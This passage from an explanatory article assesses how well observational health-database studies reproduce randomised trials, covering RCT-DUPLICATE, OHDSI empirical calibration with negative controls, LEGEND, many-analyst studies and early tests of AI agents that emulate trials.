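The researchers set three yes-or-no measures of agreement in advance. Significance agreement requires both results to fall on the same side of the line between success and failure. They counted a non-inferiority trial as a partial match if the database study met the trial's criterion but also suggested that the drug was better. Estimate agreement requires the database estimate to fall within the trial's 95% confidence interval. Standardised difference agreement requires the gap between the two estimates to be less than 1.96 times its standard error, which is roughly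 the largest gap that chance would usually produce. They also calculated the correlation between the two sets of results, which is 1 if they line up perfectly.

| | All 32 trials | 16 closely copied | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Significance agreement, full or partial | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate agreement | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Standardised difference agreement | 75% | 88% | 69% |

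These figures come from the 2023 paper. The slides in Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) give correlations of 0.80 for all the trials and 0.94 for the closely copied ones, but the difference from the paper's figures doesn't matter in practice. The correlation for the other 16 trials is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.83. Wang and Schneeweiss devised the "closely copied" category after seeing the results, so it can suggest why some copies succeeded but can't confirm it.

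On average, the database studies neither overstated nor understated treatment benefits. For a single pair of studies, though, the trial's hazard ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5 times the database study's. Some of that spread is due to chance in the trials.

### Which kind of agreement counts?

Whether a database study matches its trial can depend on the measure used. In PLATO, a trial of a drug for people with acute heart disease, the hazard ratio was 0.84. The database study's estimate of 0.92 was inside the trial's confidence interval but wasn't statistically significant, so the two studies agreed on the estimate but not on significance. For DECLARE, a trial of a diabetes drug, both results were significant, but the database estimate of 0.69 was below the trial's interval of 0.73 to 0.95.

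Imprecise trials are easy to match. PRONOUNCE, which compared two prostate cancer drugs, stopped early with a confidence interval of 0.59 to 2.79, so any database estimate between a 41% lower risk and nearly triple the risk would have agreed with it. The correlation between database and trial results would still be perfect if every database estimate were wrong by the same amount. It also depends heavily on extreme results, and removing one or two unusual trials moved the overall correlation to between 0.44 and 0.86.

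A regulator deciding whether to approve a drug may care most about whether both studies support the same decision, while a doctor weighing benefits against side effects also needs to know the size of the effect. *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations* applies another test, the "sceptical p-value", to the same 32 pairs. This measure, which comes from research on replication, assesses whether a second study would persuade someone who doubted the first.

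The published estimates can be used to count how often a significant database finding holds up, which none of these measures shows. The team could pool 30 results across databases, and 20 of them were significant. The trial found a significant effect in the same direction in 11 of those 20 cases, no significant difference in eight, and the opposite effect in one. Wang and Schneeweiss count seven of the eight cases with no significant difference as full or partial significance agreement, largely because the trials were designed only to show that the drug was no worse.

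The eight database results aren't all false findings. The EINSTEIN DVT trial of a blood thinner found a hazard ratio of 0.68 but was too small to rule out no effect, and the larger database study found 0.75. But the SAVOR-TIMI and ONTARGET trials found hazard ratios of 1.00 and 1.01 with narrow intervals, while the database studies found significant risk reductions of 19% and 17%. All eight database results favoured the drug under test. A reader who took significant database results as proof of a benefit would have been misled several times, even though the project was careful.

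### Why some copies failed

The worst disagreement was over IMPACT, which tested a three-drug inhaler against two-drug inhalers in people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). In the trial, the three-drug inhaler cut flare-ups by 15%. In the insurance claims data, people who used three drugs had 13% more flare-ups than those who used two.

The trial's design explains part of the difference. Patients had to stop their usual medicines when they joined, so someone doing well on three drugs could land in a two-drug group and lose a medicine that worked. Stopping it can cause flare-ups in the short term, which makes the three-drug inhaler look better by comparison. The project's leaders call such studies "take-away-what-works" trials, and according to their 2026 slides, 38% of patients in one of them had been on triple therapy. In everyday care, doctors seldom withdraw a working drug.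 They are more likely to add a third drug when a patient gets worse, which probably made the three-drug inhaler look harmful in the claims data.

Two other trials began with a run-in, a period of treatment before randomisation, and kept only people who responded well to one of the drugs under test. This selection favours that drug, and claims data don't show who responded.

The SAVOR-TIMI failure looks more like ordinary confounding. The trial compared an expensive new diabetes drug with a placebo. Nobody takes a placebo in everyday care, so the researchers used people on a much cheaper, older drug as a stand-in. People who get expensive drugs tend to be richer, and claims data record wealth poorly. Without matching, the new drug appeared to cut heart attacks, strokes and related deaths by 35%. Matching on more than 100 characteristics lowered that figure to 19%, but the trial found no reduction,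 so matching removed only about half of the error on the logarithmic scale.

Poor data can also distort the results of a well-designed study. In the FLAURA trial, a lung cancer drug had a hazard ratio of 0.80. Emulations of the trial gave 0.78, 0.97 and 2.93. The team's slides list problems with some of the data, including too few patients and immortal time.

In *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023) found that the gaps between trial and database results, across 29 of the pairs, were spread 1.9 times as widely as chance would produce. They tested ten differences in design between the database studies and the trials. Three explained nearly all the excess: treatment that began in hospital, where claims don't record drugs; existing treatment that patients had to stop; and drugs that take a long time to work. Slow drugs are a problem because people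 in everyday care don't stay on them. In three database studies of such drugs, median follow-up on the drug was 4 to 18 months, compared with 24 to 36 months in the trials.

So most of the disagreement may have arisen because the studies asked slightly different questions, rather than because the database studies were biased, but the evidence for this is thin. The three features occur in only ten of the 29 pairs. Six of the ten involve stopping existing treatment, and five of those six are asthma or COPD trials, so the analysis can't easily separate the effect of stopping treatment from other difficulties with inhaler studies, such as doctors giving stronger treatment to sicker patients. Heyard and colleagues also chose among 1,024 combinations of features. They tested each combination on pairs left out of the calculation, which limits the risk of fitting noise, and they describe the work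 as exploratory.

### From 32 chosen trials to other questions

RCT-DUPLICATE is weak evidence about the average database paper. Its researchers were specialists who chose trials that insurance claims data could replicate and dropped candidates that failed early checks. They also knew the results of 30 of the 32 trials when they designed the database studies, and could have unintentionally favoured choices that reproduced them. Registering the protocols stopped them from changing a design after seeing their own results, but could not rule out this bias.

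To meet this objection, the team predicted the results of seven trials before they finished. Six had reported by April 2026, and four of the predictions agreed with the trial on both the estimate and the standardised difference. The best was for SOUL, a trial of semaglutide tablets in people with diabetes. The database hazard ratio was 0.54 before adjustment and 0.85 after it, and the trial later reported 0.86. For GRADE, another diabetes trial, the prediction was 1.01 and the result was 0.79. The prediction for COBRRA-VTE, which compared two blood thinners, was in the right direction but understated the difference, at 0.67 against the trial's 0.44. These are good results for predictions made in advance, but six are too few to give a reliable success rate.

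Agreement falls when the comparison covers more kinds of study. Wang, Tang and colleagues collected 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 pairs in which the emulation copied the trial most closely. The average gap was again close to zero, and 79% of the pairs met the standardised difference measure, but only 50% had full significance agreement. Almost all the emulations were done after the trial's results were published, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol. Researchers may also have been less likely to publish emulations that did not match the trial.

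Older comparisons mostly cover observational studies that were not designed to copy a particular trial. A review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, found that the results of observational studies and randomised trials differed by only 8% on average, a gap that chance could explain. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* combined 29 reviews of drug research and also found little difference on average. Yet the two effects differed greatly in 43.2% of its comparisons, and in 17.6% they differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions. The small average difference therefore doesn't show that any single observational study is reliable.

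Another comparison, by Hemkens and colleagues, is closer to how people use databases because it included only observational studies published before the trial. Wang and colleagues report that these studies overestimated survival benefits by an average of about 31% across 16 comparisons. The studies weren't formal emulations, so poor design may explain much of the gap. But formal emulations can also fail badly. *Calibrating Observational Health Record Data Against a Randomized Trial* describes an emulation of KEYNOTE-189, a trial in which adding the drug pembrolizumab to chemotherapy halved the death rate among patients with lung cancer (a hazard ratio of 0.49). The emulation, which used health records, found a hazard ratio of 0.95. Possible reasons for the difference included patients switching treatments and inaccurate diagnoses.

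Researchers mostly want trial emulation for questions that no trial has answered. While screening papers, Wang and colleagues excluded 446 because they emulated hypothetical trials, about nine times the 49 they kept. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) points out that the decisive check in RCT-DUPLICATE was the trial itself, which the excluded papers don't have.

A partial remedy is to copy a known trial first and then change the question slightly. A British team copied ARISTOTLE in UK records, hoping to study patients whom the trials had left out, as Clinical Research News' *Trial Emulation Study Taps Real-World Data to Help Fill Evidence Gaps* (2024) reported. The Boston team has developed a procedure for this called "benchmark, expand, calibrate". For example, researchers might copy a trial of a blood thinner after hip replacement, measure the gap between the copy and the trial,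 and then study the same drug after knee replacement, allowing for a similar gap. The team acknowledges in its slides that nobody can test whether the gap stays the same. Assuming that it does is reasonable for hips and knees but harder to defend when both the patients and the comparison drug change.

### AI analysts that emulate trials

No published study has yet tested AI analysts on the whole of RCT-DUPLICATE, which has dozens of trials, protocols registered in advance and preset measures of agreement. The closest is a project at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, described in Phylo's *Scaling Agentic Clinical Trial Emulation Using Real-World EHR Data at Mount Sinai* (2026). Researchers gave Biomni, an AI agent made by Phylo, written instructions and access to the records of 12 million patients. Biomni read the trial protocols, built the patient groups, adjusted for confounders and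 estimated the effects for five trials of blood thinners, including ARISTOTLE. It emulated each trial three times from scratch, making its own choices, so that the researchers could measure how much those choices affected the estimates.

The newer drugs had less advantage over warfarin at Mount Sinai than in the trials. One likely reason is that the hospital manages warfarin doses well. British reviewers had already asked whether warfarin doses in the ARISTOTLE trial were less well controlled than was typical in the UK. The researchers built a statistical model of the gap between the hospital's results and the trials'. To test it, they left out each of the four warfarin trials in turn and predicted its result from the rest. All four results fell within the model's 95% prediction intervals.

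This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Four trials of similar drugs against the same comparator are a small and easy sample, and wide intervals would contain almost any result. Phylo doesn't report the individual hazard ratios. All the trials had been published long before, and Biomni searched the literature for typical gaps between database and trial results during the work, so it wasn't predicting unknown results.

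*From study design to executable code* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested one part of the job. Eight language models turned descriptions of 30 published emulations into settings for standard analysis software. For the 15 studies that hadn't originally used that software, overall accuracy ranged from 82% to 95%. The follow-up window was the hardest setting, with accuracy between 53% and 93%, which is worrying because a badly defined follow-up period can seriously distort a study's results. The models only had to interpret designs that people had already written, and nobody compared the resulting effect estimates with trial results.

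Li and colleagues, at the Mayo Clinic, tested whether an AI agent could find the right patients for 24 trial protocols they had written. They built four artificial hospital databases, three of them deliberately confusing. To succeed, the agent had to get five linked tables right, from the initial patient group to the final count. The researchers also gave it a clarification of one requirement partway through. On the three confusing databases, the agent succeeded in 95.1% of attempts when the researchers' software supplied the hospital's working procedures at the right stage, and in 60.4% when it had to search for those procedures itself. It never succeeded with only a description of the database.

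They also adapted two other AI systems to their hardest database, which had 1,024 tables. One was EmulatRx, a team of five agents with roles such as clinician and statistician, described in Weill Cornell Medicine's *AI Research Team Could Streamline Clinical Trial Design*. Its programs ran without error in 23 of 48 attempts but never produced a fully correct set of tables. The other, HealthFlow, ran without error in 41 and produced a fully correct set in one. Both systems might do better in the settings they were built for, but the test shows that a program can run without error and still select the wrong patients. Many of the failures produced empty patient groups, which a user would notice. Others came from linking patients' records incorrectly, which is much harder to spot.

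Some developers also want AI to check database studies against trials. Habibdoust and Song (2025), in *TrialCalibre*, propose a group of agents that would automate "benchmark, expand, calibrate", but the system is only a concept so far. TRIALSCOPE, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, uses language models to extract structured data from cancer records and then simulates trials with them. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, TRIALSCOPE's developers said that evidence on drugs need not be limited to cases where a trial exists. In an accompanying editorial, Issa Dahabreh and colleagues replied that the simulations hadn't done enough about unmeasured confounding. Better automation wouldn't fix that. An AI analyst that copied SAVOR-TIMI flawlessly from the same claims data would still find a benefit of about 19% for a drug that had none, because the data would still include too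 little information about patients' wealth.

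## Can thousands of analyses be run at once without thousands of errors?

Most questions that researchers put to health databases have no trial to check the answer against. Researchers can still measure how often a method goes wrong by running it on questions whose answers they already know, such as whether an antidepressant causes ingrown nails. Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), a research network, built mass analysis around this idea, and its members were producing tens of thousands of estimates before language models could write a working analysis. They brought the rate of false alarms on these test questions down to about one in twenty. At that rate, a study with 22,000 estimates could still include about a thousand false alarms, but OHDSI's researchers published every estimate, so readers can see how many results there were to choose from.

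### One format for many databases

An American insurer and a Korean one record the same illness under different codes in differently arranged tables, so a program written for one will fail on the other. OHDSI addresses this with a shared format, the OMOP common data model, named after the earlier Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership. Each institution translates its records into the same tables and vocabulary of diagnoses, drugs and procedures. A researcher can then write one program, and each institution runs it on its own records and sends back the results. But if an institution translates a code into the wrong diagnosis, later studies there will repeat the mistake.

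### Measuring error with negative controls

OHDSI's *Method Validity* defines a negative control as an exposure and an outcome that researchers believe have no causal connection. Confounding may still make the two correlate, for example if doctors mostly prescribe a drug to the elderly, who have more ingrown nails. A useful control is therefore open to the same kinds of bias as the real question. In a study of diet, another food would probably work as the control's exposure, but the last digit of a person's zip code would not, because it isn't subject to those biases.

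These examples come from the group that developed a way to correct p-values using negative controls. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues called the method empirical calibration in *Interpreting observational studies* (2014). An invented example shows how it works.

Suppose a study of insurance claims finds that people on a new drug have heart attacks at 1.3 times the rate of people on an older one. The logarithm of this hazard ratio is 0.26, with a standard error of 0.10. The textbook calculation assumes that if the drugs did not differ, estimates would scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.10. An estimate of 0.26 is 2.6 standard deviations from 0, which gives a p-value of about 0.01.

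The researchers then run the same analysis on 50 outcomes that neither drug affects. If the textbook assumption held, two or three of the 50 would come out significant, but 21 do. The 50 estimates average 0.10 on the log scale, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.10. Variances add, so the bias itself has a standard deviation of about 0.20 (the square root of 0.22² − 0.10²). In real data the standard error differs between outcomes, so researchers use a computer to find the average and spread of bias that best fit all the controls.

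They now use the fitted bias in place of the textbook assumption:

calibrated distance = (estimate − average bias) / √(spread of bias² + standard error²)

| | Textbook | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate to expect if the drugs do not differ | 0 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation around it | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Distance of the observed 0.26, in standard deviations | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| p-value | 0.01 | 0.47 |

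With this method and database, nearly half of unrelated outcomes would give an estimate at least as far from the average as the estimate for heart attacks. Even with unlimited data, hazard ratios between about 0.75 and 1.64 would not reach significance because of the bias.

Real bias can be much smaller and still matter. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* reports a typical error of only about 6% in either direction. Yet 10 of its 22 negative controls were significant before calibration, even at a threshold of 0.00625 instead of the usual 0.05. After calibration, none of the controls was significant, and neither was any of the eight skin diseases under study.

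### How many published findings would survive?

Schuemie's team first tried calibration in 2014, on designs borrowed from two published papers. One paper had linked isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, to acute liver injury. The other had used two designs to link a class of antidepressants to bleeding in the upper gut. A case–control design tests whether people who bled were more likely to have taken the drug than similar people who did not bleed. A self-controlled design compares each patient's rate of bleeding on and off the drug. The team repeated the three analyses in American databases, using sertraline to represent the antidepressants, and again got highly significant results. They then ran the same designs on other drugs that no product label, standard reference book or study they could find had linked to the outcome.

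| Design and question | Estimate for the drug | Unrelated drugs significant before calibration | Unrelated drugs significant after | Calibrated p-value for the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort: isoniazid and liver injury | 4.0 | 17 of 34 | 2 of 34 | 0.01 |
| Case–control: sertraline and bleeding | 2.2 | 33 of 46 | 5 of 46 | 0.71 |
| Self-controlled: sertraline and bleeding | 2.1 | 33 of 46 | 3 of 46 | 0.84 |

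In the case–control design, the average unrelated drug had an odds ratio of about 2.5, so sertraline looked slightly safer than drugs with no known connection to bleeding. Sertraline could still increase the risk of bleeding, but this design, in this database, could not distinguish a real risk of that size from bias. The isoniazid result could still be distinguished from bias because it was much larger than the results for nearly all the controls.

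Schuemie and colleagues then found 4,970 papers from the previous ten years that gave an effect estimate from observational health data in the abstract, and 82% of the estimates were significant. Nobody had run negative controls for these studies, so the team had to assume how biased they were. If the bias averaged zero with a spread of 0.25 on the log scale, only 38% of the estimates stayed significant, so at least 54% of the significant findings no longer were. If the bias averaged 0.5 with a spread of 0.5, only 14% stayed significant.

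The 54% figure depends on assuming a spread of 0.25. That is below the 0.28 to 0.54 that the team measured in its own three designs, but well above the stress study's spread of about 0.07. A finding that loses significance is not necessarily false. But the calculation shows that bias of an ordinary size would make most of the significant results in this literature nonsignificant, even before accounting for p-hacking or unpublished studies.

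### Publishing all 17,718 answers

Four years later, much the same group applied calibration to thousands of questions at once. *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2018) compared 17 treatments for depression on 22 outcomes, from nausea to stroke, in four American claims databases. Counting each pair of treatments in both directions gives 5,984 questions and, across the four databases, up to 23,936 estimates. The team dropped comparisons with fewer than 2,500 patients on either side and published all 17,718 remaining hazard ratios. The computation took five weeks on a 32-core machine.

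Every comparison followed the same rules. Patients entered when they started a treatment, and follow-up ended when they stopped it. Software built each propensity score from whatever the database recorded, rather than from confounders a researcher had picked. The score for comparing stroke risk between duloxetine and sertraline used 59,038 characteristics, while an earlier published study of a similar question had used 74. The results agreed closely, with hazard ratios of 1.13 in the mass study and 1.01 in the earlier one, neither statistically significant.

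The team also ran 52 negative controls, including ingrown nails and Lyme disease. They made 156 positive controls by adding simulated cases to the negative controls until the true hazard ratio was 1.5, 2 or 4, and used both sets to calibrate the confidence intervals. Of the 2,570 comparisons with enough data in all four databases, 83% showed little disagreement between them after calibration, up from 58% before.

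The 17,718 estimates looked very different from those in journals. For comparison, the team extracted 59,196 estimates from the abstracts of 24,027 observational papers on all subjects. More than 80% of these published estimates were statistically significant, and their number dropped sharply just past a p-value of 0.05. The 17,718 estimates showed no such drop, and many were close to no effect. The contrast probably overstates how much goes unpublished, because researchers may choose hypotheses that are likely to be true and tend to put their most striking numbers in the abstract. Even so, a sharp drop at exactly 0.05 is hard to explain without selective reporting.

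Publishing every result lets readers count the tests, which they can't do when most go unpublished, but it does not reduce the number of false positives. Schuemie and colleagues deliberately left their results uncorrected for multiple testing, because the right correction depends on which questions a reader has. A reader with one question can look up one answer, but a reader who searches the table for the smallest p-values has to correct for all the results searched, and nothing ensures that they will.

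### Blood pressure drugs in nine databases

The most ambitious use of the approach compared drugs for high blood pressure. American guidelines recommend several classes of these drugs without ranking them. In *Comprehensive comparative effectiveness and safety of first-line antihypertensive drug classes*, Suchard, Schuemie and colleagues (2019) followed 4.9 million people starting their first blood pressure drug, using nine databases from the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They called the project LEGEND (Large-scale Evidence Generation and Evaluation in a Network of Databases).

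The LEGEND team compared five drug classes with one another, which makes ten pairs. It compared each pair on 55 outcomes, in nine databases and in a pooled analysis, with two definitions of follow-up and two ways of using the propensity score. That produced 22,000 estimates (10 × 55 × 10 × 2 × 2) for 550 distinct questions, or 40 per question. A conventional researcher could have picked any one of those 40. The LEGEND team fixed the protocol in advance and put all the results on a public website with the code.

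Calibrating the estimates with 76 negative controls raised the share of controls whose 95% confidence interval contained the true value from 86.7% to 96.7%. Most comparisons of effectiveness showed no difference between drug classes. The main exception was that people starting thiazide diuretics, an old and cheap class, had fewer heart attacks than people starting ACE inhibitors (hazard ratio 0.84, interval 0.75 to 0.95), and similarly fewer strokes and admissions for heart failure. Yet 48% of the patients had started on an ACE inhibitor and only 17% on a thiazide.

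The method also found known side effects, such as cough with ACE inhibitors and low potassium with thiazides. The heart attack result is harder to judge. Three randomised trials had compared the two classes, and their pooled estimate of 1.2 was in the opposite direction, though its interval of 0.78 to 2.0 includes LEGEND's figure. Suchard and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate did not match any of the three trials, but the trials' results also differed markedly from one another.

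The claims databases had no blood pressure readings. One set of hospital and clinic records included them, and there the team added blood pressure to the adjustment. Only three of 90 estimates gained or lost statistical significance, but one of them compared heart attacks on thiazides and on ACE inhibitors. It moved from 0.81 to 0.85 and was no longer significant. The shift is small, and thiazide users in those records started with the highest blood pressure, which would tend to make thiazides look worse. The check therefore weakens the pooled result only slightly, although it can't rule out confounding in the databases without readings.

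*Objective study validity diagnostics* (Conover, Ryan and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the same project, was much stricter about which estimates to read. It proposes that researchers set pass marks in advance and look at a result only if the analysis passes. The tests cover statistical power, the balance between the groups, how far the analysed patients resemble the intended ones, and the error measured on negative controls. A fifth test, equipoise, requires that at least half the patients could plausibly have received either drug, judging by their records.

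Of 471,321 estimates in LEGEND's full blood pressure results, only 11.5% passed all five tests. In a separate set of 11,716 negative control analyses, 15.2% of the confidence intervals wrongly excluded "no effect" before any filtering, compared with 3.9% of those that passed. Equipoise alone brought the figure down to 4.7%. So the easiest way to avoid thousands of errors may be to discard most of the analyses before seeing their results. Conover and colleagues could not tell how many real effects the filtering would also discard, because their test included only analyses with no true effect.

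### Controls that don't share the problem

Calibration assumes that the bias in the question being studied comes from the same distribution as the bias in the controls. This may not hold for a newly marketed drug, which may go to different patients than the older drugs used as its controls. In *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016), Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen pointed out that nobody knows how far real data depart from this assumption. In their simulations, mild departures made calibrated p-values too cautious, and extreme ones left too many false positives. They judged routine use of the method "premature" and preferred to report chance error and systematic error separately.

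Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues replied in *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016) that the most worrying simulation was unrealistic. Every negative control in it had an odds ratio near 3 while the real question had almost no bias, and they argued that any sensible researcher would abandon a method that gave such results. In their own data, the controls erred in both directions by widely varying amounts, so the bias in a real question probably falls within that range. When they calibrated each control using only the others, about 5% were significant, as they should be. They conceded that this check shows that the controls resemble one another, and that they had no evidence that it carries over to other questions.

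Empirical calibration can make results more reliable, but how much it helps depends on the controls. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* simulated an unmeasured confounder that left 95% confidence intervals containing the true value only 31% of the time. Calibration raised this to between 79% and 91% with suitable controls, but to only 36% with unsuitable ones, so the "calibrated" result would have been almost as misleading as the original.

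Calibration also makes real effects harder to detect, as Schuemie and his co-authors acknowledged from the start. When they compared two painkillers, celecoxib and diclofenac, without any adjustment, the estimates for the controls were so scattered that no estimate between 0.6 and 2.1 could be significant after calibration. They blame the unadjusted comparison and say calibration only exposed its bias. Once they matched patients by propensity score, most of the bias disappeared and calibration changed little. This is a fair reply when a better design exists, but when none does, a regulator watching for a drug that raises the risk of heart attacks by 30% gets no warning.

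### Wrong in three databases at once

A uniform design can repeat the same mistake across every analysis, a risk that one-off studies avoid. The depression study is an example. Its results matched four of the five findings from randomised trials used to check them, but not the finding that bupropion causes fewer sexual problems than drugs such as sertraline. The study found the opposite in three databases. In the largest, people starting bupropion had a calibrated hazard ratio for decreased libido of 1.43 compared with people starting sertraline, with an interval of 1.09 to 1.89, which excludes a ratio of 1, meaning no effect.

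The likely cause is that doctors choose bupropion for patients who already have sexual problems or worry about them, and claims data contain little about either. Ingrown nails and Lyme disease have nothing to do with that choice, so they could not reveal the bias as negative controls. Agreement between databases was falsely reassuring, because doctors in all of them were following the same sensible advice.

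Schuemie and colleagues do not deny such failures, but they argue that the freedom to customise each study is a main cause of unreliable results. They want critics to propose changes to the standard design, test them on controls and, if they help, apply them to every analysis. One discovery about bupropion could then improve thousands of estimates. But somebody has to notice the error first, and people noticed this one because trials had already given the answer.

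### What one user's AI analyst is missing

OHDSI's record suggests that the fixed design, the controls and the full reporting serve different purposes. A fixed design stops researchers from trying specifications until one gives the result they want, but it can still be badly biased, as the 2014 designs were. Controls measure that bias, and diagnostic tests screen out the worst results. Full reporting doesn't correct any estimates, but it keeps readers from seeing only the significant ones. Most of the evidence comes from the people who built the system, several of them employed by the drug maker Johnson & Johnson, though they have published the code and results for others to check.

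An AI analyst working for one person may write a new design for each request, in which case nobody has measured how often that design finds effects that aren't there. It typically works on one database, and its user has no obligation to publish the analyses that found no effect.

Controls are the easiest of the three to add. Once an AI analyst has written a script for one outcome, running it on 50 more takes almost no extra work. Choosing the 50 takes more care because someone has to search labels and literature for evidence of a connection. If a language model guesses wrong, the resulting calibration will look as sound as a good one. The problem is serious enough among human researchers that Zhang (2025), in *The Fine Art of Tolerance*, is working on a version of calibration for controls that are only partly valid.

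Users can also search for the set of controls that gives the result they want. *Empirical-Null Calibration Challenges Comparative CNS Safety Signals for Androgen-Receptor Pathway Inhibitors* re-examined side-effect reports to the FDA about four prostate cancer drugs. Five of 22 apparent warning signals remained after calibration. Whether any of those also remained after correction for multiple testing depended on how the researchers estimated the spread of the controls. A user could have an AI analyst try both methods with several lists of controls, then report only the result that suited them. *Negative controls and how to use them* therefore includes advice on setting thresholds before the analysis.

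Developers have begun to connect language models to OHDSI's tools, which may supply the fixed part of the design. *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization* (2025) is about translating medical terms into the shared vocabulary. *FastOMOP* (2026) proposes an architecture in which agents generate evidence from databases in the OMOP format, and *Ascent* (2026) presents an agent system for analysing clinical data. OHDSI also has its own project, StudyAgent.

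An agent that fills in settings for OHDSI's tested software has fewer ways to introduce bugs or make hidden choices than one that writes its own statistical code. It still chooses who counts as a patient, when follow-up starts and which drug serves as the comparison. In the test by Kim and colleagues, language models got the follow-up window wrong more often than any other setting. Automatically running the negative controls with the same settings might catch some of those mistakes, because a badly placed follow-up window tends to distort unrelated outcomes too. It would not stop a user from running the analysis twenty times with different settings and keeping one result.

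## Do different analysts, human or AI, get the same answer from the same data?

Different analysts usually get different answers from the same data, even when nobody is looking for a particular result. In several many-analyst studies, independent teams tested the same hypothesis on the same data and disagreed about the effect's size, its statistical significance and sometimes its direction. AI analysts also disagree, though in two experiments on financial data their answers mostly varied less than people's did, partly because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. That tendency can also lead every copy to make the same mistake.

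### Human teams with one dataset

In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published the first study of this kind. They gave 29 teams the same football records and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for darker-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost triple the odds). Twenty of the 29 teams found statistically significant higher odds for darker-skinned players.

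Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams worked with up to five waves of survey data from 31 countries. The organisers removed most of the usual reasons to look for a striking result by promising everyone co-authorship whatever they found and asking each team to submit its plan before running its models. The 71 teams that produced numbers ran 1,253 models. A little more than half of the estimates did not differ significantly from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 17% were significantly positive. Teams drew 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and judged it untestable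 in 12.

The organisers then tried to explain the spread by cataloguing the decisions behind every model and analysing the 107 that at least three teams had made. These decisions accounted for 2.6% of the variation in the estimates, and the researchers' expertise and beliefs for at most 1.2%, which left about 95% unexplained. Some of that share may be unexplained because, with only 71 teams, the calculation could include just a few of the 107 decisions at a time. The finding about beliefs is also open to doubt. According to *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), anti-immigration researchers tended to find that immigration reduces support for the welfare state, while pro-immigration researchers using the same data tended to find the opposite.

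Analysts disagreed partly because the question was open to interpretation. "Immigration" could mean the number of immigrants in a country or the number arriving each year, and "support" could mean the answer to any of six survey items. One critic, Engzell, responded to the study with a reminder to specify hypotheses carefully. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agreed, but said they had meant to copy a common situation in the social sciences, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that look suitable for testing it. Researchers who use health surveys face the same situation, and a question such as "is this blood marker linked to depression?" is at least as open to interpretation.

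### The nonstandard error

Menkveld and colleagues (2024), in *Nonstandard Errors*, asked 164 teams to test the same six hypotheses about how a financial market had changed, using the same 720 million trades in futures on an index of large European companies. They called the variation in estimates between researchers the nonstandard error, and found it was similar in size to the standard error, which covers only variation due to chance. Nonstandard errors were smaller for work that other researchers could reproduce or had rated highly, and the participants underestimated them. In the estimates listed by Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) in *AI “Errors”*, the middle half of the teams reported changes in market efficiency between −6.2% and +0.5% a year, and the most extreme team reported +74,491%.

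Differences between analysts' choices can raise the rate of false findings, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a drug has no effect, the analysts' estimates centre on that true value, and the middle half of them spans one standard error. On a bell curve the middle half spans 1.35 standard deviations, so the analysts' choices add variation with a standard deviation of 0.74 standard errors to the variation from chance. Variances add, so the total standard deviation is √(1² + 0.74²), or about 1.24 standard errors. An analyst who allows only for chance will then find a significant effect about 12% of the time instead of 5%, even without p-hacking. In a database 25 times larger, the standard error is a fifth as big, but the spread between analysts need not shrink. If it stays the same, the false positive rate rises to about 61%.

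### Rebuilding published health studies

Unlike a many-analyst study, which leaves the method open, a reproduction has researchers try to follow a published method, so any difference in results comes from what the paper left out, from mistakes or from changes in the data. Much the same Boston group that copied the 32 drug trials ran a large test of this kind, the REPEAT initiative. In *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data*, Wang, Sreedhara and colleagues (2022) rebuilt 150 published studies using the same American insurance claims and British primary care records as the originals. They did not look at a study's findings until they had finished their own version.

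Most rebuilt estimates were close to the originals. Across the 118 studies that compared treatments, the two had a correlation of 0.85. The ratio between them was typically 1.0 and fell between 0.9 and 1.1 in half of the studies, but it ranged from 0.3 to 2.1. The two estimates pointed in the same direction 82% of the time. In 16% of the studies, one had a p-value of 0.01 or less and the other a p-value above 0.05. The rebuilt estimate was closer to no effect in 52% of cases, about what chance would give, so the original authors had not systematically exaggerated their results beyond what their stated methods produce.

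Of the 250 papers the team checked for clear reporting, only three required no assumptions about the main design choices. Most papers (89%) explained when a patient entered the study, but at most 55% of those that measured time on a drug explained how, including how early refills were handled. In 21% of the rebuilt studies, the population was less than half or more than twice the original size.

The timing of events caused many of the differences. One study of people with the lung disease COPD required more than one confirming test result without specifying whether the tests had to come before or after the diagnosis. Because of that and similar gaps, the two versions differed in size by 26%. Definitions of outcomes caused other differences. In a study of atrial fibrillation, the paper's text defined an event as a main diagnosis in hospital, while the validation study it cited included any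 diagnosis. The original hazard ratio was 0.6 times the team's estimate under the first definition and 1.4 times under the second, so neither reproduced it. Sometimes the data had changed. The team's version of a study of benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, had older, sicker patients and more deaths, largely because the data provider had since revised its records for earlier years.

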